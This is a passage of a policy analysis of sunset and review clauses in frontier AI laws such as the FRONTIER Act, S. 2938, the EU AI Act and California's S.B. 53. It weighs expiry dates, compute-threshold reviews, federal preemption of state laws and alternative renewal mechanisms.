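The FRONTIER Act relies on reviews instead of expiry dates. The Under Secretary for AI Security must review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks at least once a year and update them where necessary. The bill sets no review schedule for the rules on licensing IVOs, although those rules may go out of date just as quickly.

At least every two years, the Under Secretary must also review the coverage thresholds for computing power, revenue and AI spending. The Under Secretary may raise them but not lower them. Any increase takes effect at least 180 days after publication and applies only to obligations that arise from then on.

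The Under Secretary can raise thresholds but not lower them, which fits poorly with the standard for setting them. The Under Secretary must choose the level that best includes the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and excludes the rest, while taking account of better algorithms. Better algorithms make smaller training runs more dangerous, which is a reason to lower the threshold. If the 2029 review found that a run of 2 × 10^25 operations could produce a model as dangerous as Heron, the Under Secretary could publish that finding but couldn't extend the law to the new model.

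A small developer could reasonably want only Congress to be able to lower the threshold, because lowering it would impose duties on companies that Congress had never considered. However, the bill requires the Under Secretary to determine only "whether an increase is warranted". Congress could keep the power to lower the threshold and still require the Under Secretary to report every two years on whether to do so.

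The 180 days' notice would also be much more useful if the threshold could fall, because newly covered companies would need time to write a safety framework and hire an auditor. Companies that a higher threshold would release from the law need much less time to prepare, yet they would have to keep complying for another six months.

S. 2938 lets the Energy Secretary propose a broader or narrower definition of the systems it covers, but the new definition takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. That requires a majority in both chambers and normally the president's signature, so changing the definition is not much easier than passing a new law.

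Congress would get other reports under the FRONTIER Act, including annual reports on safety incidents and on the market for IVOs, and a report every six months on emergency orders. None of these has to cover whether the Act as a whole is working.

### Review clauses in Europe and California

The EU AI Act has no expiry date. As adopted in 2024, Article 112 requires the European Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. By August 2029, and every four years after that, the Commission must report on the whole Act and propose amendments if necessary. Those reports could lead to changes in the Act, because the Commission normally proposes EU legislation.

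The Commission can also raise or lower the 10^25 threshold without a new law. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within a few months.

California's S.B. 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to assess the law's definitions of frontier models and developers by 1 January 2027, and every year after that. The department must consider whether a developer could tell, before training a model, that the law would cover it. It then sends its recommendations to the legislature, which doesn't have to respond.

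| Text | What expires | Scheduled review | Who can change the compute threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Testing programme, after 7 years | Plan for permanent oversight, updated yearly | Congress, on the Energy Secretary's proposal |
| Great American AI Act draft | Preemption, after 3 years | None in the sponsors' summary | Not covered in the sponsors' summary |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | No duty on developers, and not the preemption | Framework rules yearly, thresholds every 2 years | Under Secretary, upwards only |
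| EU AI Act | No duty on developers | Lists yearly, whole Act every 4 years from 2029 | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects |
| S.B. 53 | Nothing | Definitions yearly | Legislature |

The EU has already amended its Act once, well before the 2029 report. The duties on high-risk systems, which are used in areas such as hiring and medical devices, were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but technical standards to help companies comply were not ready. In November 2025, the Commission proposed in its Digital Omnibus package to start the duties only after it had confirmed that the standards and other support were available. Companies would then have had six or twelve months to comply, depending on the type of system. Without confirmation, the duties would have started on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028.

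The final law kept those two dates and dropped the condition. According to The National Law Review, it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first set of duties would have begun. Companies can now plan around known dates, but the duties will start then whether or not the standards are finished.

### The argument for a sunset

The argument for putting an expiry date in a frontier AI law runs roughly like this:

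1. Today's rules will soon be wrong.
2. Legislatures seldom revisit laws unless something prompts them.
3. An expiry date will prompt them.
4. The cost of a lapse is bearable.
5. Therefore, frontier AI laws should expire.

Some of today's rules, such as compute thresholds, will soon be wrong, but a duty to report the theft of a model's weights could be as useful in 2036 as it is now. Rules can also be wrong because they cover too little. If dangerous models began to fall below the 10^26 threshold, letting the law expire would also remove the rules for models above it. The claim that rules become outdated therefore supports expiry dates for numbers and methods more than for duties.

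There is good evidence that Congress neglects old technology laws. A 1986 statute let investigators obtain emails more than 180 days old without a warrant, when few people left messages on a server that long. By 2016, people kept emails for years. The House voted 419 to 0 that year to require a warrant, but the bill died in the Senate.

AI has attracted much more attention than email did. Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, and neither Colorado nor the EU needed an expiry date to act. According to CCIA, a technology trade group, states introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy called the seven weeks between the June draft and the FRONTIER Act "astounding" in a comment that Rep. Lori Trahan's office published. But redrafting a bill is much easier than passing it, and Congress still has not passed a frontier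 AI law.

A law's start date can also prompt legislators to act. Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the state's old law about six weeks before the old law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, and the Omnibus came into force just before the EU's high-risk duties would have started. If legislators miss a start date, the law takes effect instead of ending as it would at an expiry date. A legislature could therefore schedule stricter duties to begin in three years, which would give developers a reason to ask for a review.

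An expiry date creates pressure for a vote, but legislators may renew the law without improving it, as Congress did with the cyber information-sharing law in February 2026. They also need evidence of how the law is working. Suppose the FRONTIER Act had a three-year sunset and officials took six months to write the rules for IVOs, then another six to license the first one. The largest developers would have another year to hire an IVO, which would have up to six months to submit its first report. Congress could have as little as six months of reports before the law expired, and committees would have to start work on renewal before most of those reports arrived.

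The seven-year period in S. 2938 allows enough time to gather evidence, but AI can change a great deal in seven years. No single period both allows time for evidence and keeps up with AI, which is a reason to review the numbers in the law often and the whole law less often.

Whether a lapse in a licensing law is acceptable depends mainly on how long it lasts. Suppose the law reduces the yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by half a percentage point, which is worth $50 billion a year. Suppose also that a sunset clause has a 30% chance of producing a better law, which would reduce the yearly chance by another tenth of a point for five years. That improvement would be worth $50 billion, so a 30% chance of it is worth $15 billion. If the clause also has a 20% chance of causing a lapse, the expected cost is $10 billion for each year the lapse would last.

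On these invented figures, the sunset is worth having if a lapse would last less than 18 months. A six-week lapse would be well within that limit, but the federal chemical security programme's lapse of more than two years would have exceeded it.

The sum probably understates the danger of a lapse, because developers could wait for one and then release several risky models at once. It also leaves out what developers would save during the lapse, but that saving would have to be very large to matter beside a possible loss of $10 trillion. People who think catastrophe is much less likely than this will reasonably worry less about a lapse and more about a bad law that nobody repeals.

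A lapse would also do less damage if state laws still applied, which depends on whether the preemption lapses too.

### If only the duties or only the preemption expires

An expiry date on duties protects developers, who might otherwise have to follow outdated rules for decades. If preemption expires, that protects states and their residents, who might otherwise have to depend on a federal law that turned out to be weak. A bill can include either expiry date without the other. The table assumes a ban on state duties like the one in the July bill.

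| Federal duties | Ban on state duties | What Heron's maker must follow |
|---|---|---|
| In force | In force | Federal duties |
| In force | Expired | Federal duties and those of any state that has acted |
| Expired | In force | General laws, such as negligence law, but no frontier rules on transparency, audits or incidents |
| Expired | Expired | State duties only |

The public would be worst off if the federal duties expired but the ban on state laws remained. California could not enforce its own safety law, and no federal duties would apply in its place. AI developers would be deregulated even though no legislator had voted for that.

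If both expired, some state laws would probably come back into force automatically. In *Tua v. Carriere* (1886), the Supreme Court held that a Louisiana insolvency law suspended by a federal bankruptcy law revived when Congress repealed the federal law, without the state having to pass it again. The same reasoning should cover S.B. 53 and the New York and Illinois laws. It is less clear that it would cover a state law passed during the ban, because section 9 forbids states to "adopt" such laws as well as to enforce them.

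The June draft would have let its preemption of state law expire while developers' federal duties continued. Developers could then have faced state duties as well, and new state laws would probably have followed quickly. Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress after the November elections, in which Democrats took full control of six more state governments.

Whether the preemption or the duties expire affects who has more power in the next negotiation. Developers would dislike an expiry date on the preemption, but it would give them a reason to return to Congress. If Heron's maker wanted the preemption renewed, safety groups could ask for better audits in exchange. If the duties expired instead, safety groups would need the renewal and developers could ask for concessions.

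The industry objects that three years is too short to plan around. Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, told the December panel that the real question was whether there would be a "harmonized national approach". His group's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue as companies adopted AI faster. That estimate depends on the group's own assumptions, but if they are right, a freeze that ended around 2030 would bring only part of the benefit.

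A mismatch can also occur at the start of a law. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would apply as soon as the president signed the bill, but large developers would have a year to publish their first safety frameworks. For most of that year, they might have no enforceable duty under state or federal law to publish one. The duty to hire an IVO would begin later, a year after the Under Secretary first licensed an IVO that could take on the work. If the Under Secretary never licensed one, the duty would never begin, and Illinois still couldn't enforce its own requirement for outside evaluation. Developers would have to hire someone to check that they had followed their own frameworks, but not to judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

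Rep. Lori Trahan's office, in *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), describes the Act's preemption of state law as matched to "the governance functions the Act occupies". Congress could also match the timing by adding a clause that applies each part of section 9 only while the corresponding federal duty is in force. Trahan's floor would largely solve the same problem if the final text compares state laws with the federal duties actually in force, because almost any state duty is more protective than an expired federal one.

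### Alternatives to a plain expiry date

A review clause avoids the risk of a gap in the law, but legislators can ignore the review. One remedy is a legal duty to respond. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 requires each chamber of Congress to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending each national emergency. Congress largely ignored this requirement for more than forty years, until a dispute over President Trump's border wall in 2019. Courts are unlikely to order Congress to hold a vote, so such a duty works only if some members want to enforce it.

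A licensing law could let any senator call up a simple renewal bill in the final year, with limited debate and no filibuster, much as Congress has done for trade agreements. The Senate could then pass the renewal with a majority instead of the sixty votes needed to end a filibuster. The president could still veto the renewal, and either chamber could change its own rules, but a single committee chair would find it much harder to block the vote.

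A duty to respond is easier to place on a regulator, because courts can enforce it. Congress could let the 10^26 threshold expire after three years and fall to 10^25 unless the regulator had chosen a new one and published its reasons. If officials did nothing, the law would cover more models instead of none. The largest developers would probably press for a timely review to keep the stricter threshold from applying to their smaller models.

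Another option is to let a power continue automatically unless someone objects. The Commission's power to change the EU's compute threshold lasts five years from August 2024 and is then extended for another five unless either the Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the first period ends.

Congress can't copy this exactly. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a provision that let one chamber cancel an official's decision, because Congress must normally act through both chambers and present the result to the president. An American licensing law that continued unless Congress passed a new law to end it would just be a permanent law. Automatic continuation would make a difference only if it were brief. The law could, for example, expire after five years but continue for one more if a renewal bill had passed at least one committee by then. A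 president or a developer might challenge even that, since a single committee's vote would have a legal effect.

Congress could also tie expiry to a measurable event, but some events would be bad choices. For example, if Heron's reporting duties ended after three years without a serious incident, developers would have a strong reason not to report one, and a lack of incidents might mean that the duties were working.

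A measurable event would be a better trigger for preemption. Congress could leave state audit laws in force until every very large developer had received its first IVO report, and restore them if any of these developers went twelve months without a new one. Anyone with the list of developers and the dates of their reports could check this condition. It would also stop an administration that disliked federal oversight from blocking state audits by refusing to license an IVO.

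EU legislators considered tying duties to an uncertain event but chose fixed dates instead, which is a warning about this approach. However, European companies would have been waiting to learn when new duties began, whereas American developers under the audit condition would keep following existing state laws. They could also bring the federal system into force sooner by hiring an IVO early.
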